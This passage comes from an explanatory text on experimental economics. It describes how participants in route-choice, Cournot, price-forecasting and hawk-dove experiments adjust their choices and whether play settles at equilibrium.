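The average number of drivers on each road was close to equilibrium, but the numbers fluctuated until the end of the sessions. Unlike the commuters who learned by multiplicative weights, these drivers didn't all switch roads together, perhaps partly because some of them made opposite choices after the same experience.

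In *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2002) describe two responses to a slow trip. Some drivers showed a "direct" response and were more likely to change roads after a slow trip than after a fast one. Others showed a "contrary" response and were more likely to stay after a slow trip. The contrary response makes sense for a driver who expects everyone else to leave a crowded road, but this kind of forecasting isn't simple learning.

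Mixing the two kinds of driver makes the population's response less steep. If half the drivers leave a road when it was crowded and half return to it, their reactions partly cancel out, so the number on the road changes less than it would if everyone avoided crowded roads. This can keep the total near equilibrium even though both kinds of driver keep switching roads.

### Four firms that should have kept swinging

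People in market entry and route choice experiments choose between only two actions. In Cournot experiments they choose how much to produce, and theory predicts that four identical firms will swing ever more widely around equilibrium if they all keep choosing best responses at the same time.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested this with 48 people who played as firms in groups of four. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8 units, for a total of 79.2. If every firm always played its best response to the previous round, total output would eventually alternate between 0 and 198.

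In six groups, every firm could change its output in each of the 40 rounds. In the other six, each firm had a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change its output in any round and otherwise repeated its previous output. This should stabilise the market, because with four firms the swings die out when less than 80 per cent of the adjustment happens at once. Everyone knew the demand and the costs, and an on-screen calculator gave the most profitable output for any total produced by the other firms. Participants used it in two rounds out of three, on average.

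The unrestricted groups did not swing between the extremes. Over the last 20 rounds, their total output averaged 84.0, compared with 82.6 in the restricted groups, and Huck and colleagues found no significant difference. The standard deviation of total output, its typical distance from the average, fell from 13.6 in the first half to 8.2 in the second half in the unrestricted groups, and from 16.4 to 10.0 in the restricted ones. Individual outputs also settled fairly well, with the most common choices around 19.8.

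The market settled because people didn't play best responses, even though they could find them by pressing a button. Only about 5 per cent of choices matched the best response exactly. In the unrestricted groups, about half of the choices either left output unchanged or moved it less than 80 per cent of the way to the best response, and a fifth moved it in the wrong direction.

Huck and colleagues estimated that people in the unrestricted groups closed about 43 per cent of the gap between their old output and the best response, and also about 32 per cent of the gap between their old output and the average of the other three firms. If every firm copies the average of the others, their outputs move closer together but the total stays the same, because each firm's output counts for a third in the choices of three other firms.

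Only the 43 per cent move towards the best response therefore affects how the total changes. With four firms, moving a fraction λ of the way to the best response multiplies the gap between the total and its equilibrium value by 1 − 2.5λ. For λ = 0.43 this is about −0.07, so the total should be almost back at equilibrium after one round. The measured correlation between one round's total and the next was −0.04. The participants' own inertia was almost exactly strong enough to remove the swings. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about simultaneous best responses, which assumes that firms move all the way to their best responses.

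Fictitious play also fits the totals. It predicts a correlation of about 0 in the unrestricted groups and about 1/3 in the restricted ones, where the measured correlation was 0.39. But in almost half of their choices, people moved away from the fictitious-play output. Several learning rules can produce nearly the same path for the total, so we can infer little about how people learn from the fact that the total settles.

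The participants saw the other firms' total output but not each firm's output or profit, so they couldn't copy the most profitable firm. Such copying would push total output towards the competitive level, which was 99 here. Total output was only 4 to 6 per cent above the Nash level.

Huck and colleagues compare their results with two other Cournot experiments. James Cox and Mark Walker studied markets with two firms. In one version, the equilibrium in which both firms produce is stable under best responses, and play converged to it. In the other it is unstable, and play almost never came near it. This is consistent with the four-firm result, because the four-firm market becomes stable if firms adjust gradually. In the unstable two-firm market, the firms' responses to each other are so steep that gradual adjustment doesn't help, as with the two villages.

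In the other experiment, Stephen Rassenti and colleagues had five firms with different costs. Total output converged, but individual firms' outputs did not.

### Forecasting prices

In the cobweb model, farmers plant according to the price they expect. Experimenters can test this directly by asking people to forecast a price and having a computer calculate the resulting price. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, put 78 people into 13 markets of six and paid them for accurate forecasts.

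They used two kinds of market. In one, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more. In the other, higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors who expect a share to rise buy it. Kirchkamp's *Discussion* of the experiment sets out the two price rules. If f is the average forecast, and apart from small random shocks, the price is

(20/21)(123 − f) in the farmers' market and (20/21)(3 + f) in the investors' market.

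Each forecaster wants to match the price. In the farmers' market, the best forecast falls by about 0.95 units when the average forecast rises by one, so forecasts are strategic substitutes. In the investors' market, the best forecast rises by the same amount, so forecasts are strategic complements. Both markets have a single equilibrium price of 60.

If everyone forecasts the last price, its distance from 60 shrinks by about 5 per cent each round in both markets and halves in about 14 rounds. The markets differ only in that the price alternates above and below 60 in the farmers' market and stays on one side in the investors' market.

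*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2007), a later version of the study, reports that prices converged quickly to equilibrium in the farmers' markets. Prices in the investors' markets were prone to large fluctuations and could stay away from equilibrium for a long time.

Gradual adjustment accounts for much of this difference, because it speeds up convergence when forecasts are substitutes and slows it down when they are complements. Suppose that people correct only half of their last forecasting error. In the farmers' market, the gap between the average forecast and 60 then shrinks to 1/42 of its size each round, so it almost disappears after one round. In the investors' market, it shrinks only to 41/42 of its size each round, and 79 per cent of it remains after ten rounds.

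People who follow trends widen the difference between the investors' market and the farmers' market. In the investors' market, if everyone expects a rising price to keep rising, it does, which confirms the trend. In the farmers' market, the same expectation makes the price fall, so people soon stop expecting the trend to continue.

The farmers' market had a steepness just below 1, where even simultaneous best responses converge. *Learning in cobweb experiments* also covers markets that are unstable or strongly unstable in theory. Participants forecast the next price from past prices and their own past predictions, without knowing the equations behind it. Prices stayed close to equilibrium in the stable market, but in the unstable ones they fluctuated more than random shocks alone would explain. People's caution was therefore not always enough to offset a steep response.

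In *The Instability of a Heterogeneous Cobweb Economy* (Sonnemans, Hommes and colleagues, 1999), participants submitted complete forecasting strategies, which then played against one another. In the final round, 60 per cent of the price fluctuations appeared to be chaotic. When all simulated forecasters used the same strategy, prices typically settled at equilibrium or in a regular cycle far from it. Mixing different strategies often produced irregular prices that stayed near equilibrium, much like attendance in the El Farol bar problem.

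### One group or two

Theory predicts that a population playing the hawk-dove game will settle at a stable mixture of hawks and doves if everyone meets everyone, but that if two groups meet only each other, one group will become hawks and the other doves. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested both predictions with the same people and the same payoffs.

In most sessions, 12 people played 20 periods of two minutes each. Each person chose between hawk and dove, which had neutral labels in the experiment, and could switch at any moment. The screen continuously showed their earnings and what their opponents were doing. If a share x of the opponents were hawks, a hawk earned 15 − 15x and a dove earned 9 − 6x, so both earned the same at x = 2/3.

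In half of the periods, each player faced all the others. In the other half, the players formed two groups and each player faced only the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but nobody was told which was in force or when it changed, so players could only react to their payoffs. People acted at different times on up-to-date information, which comes close to the assumptions behind continuous adjustment.

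The table compares the predictions with the estimated outcomes at the end of a period.

| | One group: predicted | One group: observed | Two groups: predicted | Two groups: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference in hawk share between the two halves of the players | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

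The predicted difference of 21 points with one group is what chance would produce if everyone chose hawk with a probability of 2/3.

With one group, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed near it. Hawks and doves earn the same at two thirds, so players near that share lost little by using the worse-paid action, and only about 60 per cent were using the better-paid one at any moment. Oprea and colleagues found that many players specialised, some mostly as hawks and others mostly as doves, rather than all randomising in the same way.

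With two groups, the players moved towards the split even though it was very unequal, with hawks earning 15 and doves 3 when it is complete. On average, by the end of a period, about one player in the hawkish group was still playing dove, and one or two in the dovish group were still playing hawk. The incentives help to explain why the dovish group was less consistent. A hawk who switches from a complete split loses 6, whereas a dove who switches loses only 3.

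Which group became the hawks depended on both the starting point and the groups' past behaviour. The computer gave each player a random action at the start of every period, and in some periods one group started with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer. Theory predicts that the first group will become the hawks. When the start favoured the group that had been more hawkish in the previous period, that group kept its role in 17 of 19 cases. When the start favoured the other group, the groups kept their roles in 9 of 20 cases and switched in 11.

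The split takes time to develop. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman, summarised by Oprea and colleagues, people in two groups played hawk-dove for only 10 to 16 rounds, with everyone choosing at once. Play came close to the predicted split in only 14 per cent of cases and stayed near the even mixture in 81 per cent. From so few rounds, researchers could easily have concluded that the even mixture was stable.

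When the groups are alike, the payoffs don't determine which one gives way. Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq show in *Beyond Hawks and Doves* that making one group stronger need not make coordination harder, even though it makes the groups more unequal. The weaker group then loses less when coordination fails.

In real life, people rarely interact only with members of their own group or only with outsiders. *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* also tested the theory of partial mixing in a continuous-time experiment. The results largely confirmed it, including the prediction that how players mix determines whether the groups behave alike or differently. Benndorf and colleagues later tested 48 variants of such games, including some with payoffs other than those of hawk-dove. The results again largely fit the theory, with some systematic deviations.

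Random errors can explain some of the differences between the predictions and what people do. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) studied noisy best responses in a hawk-dove game. They predicted that errors would make people play hawk less often when almost everyone meets everyone, and would make the split between groups less extreme when groups meet mostly each other. They found both effects in their data. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, the split was 60 points instead of the predicted 100, which fits this pattern, but single groups were, if anything, slightly more hawkish than predicted.
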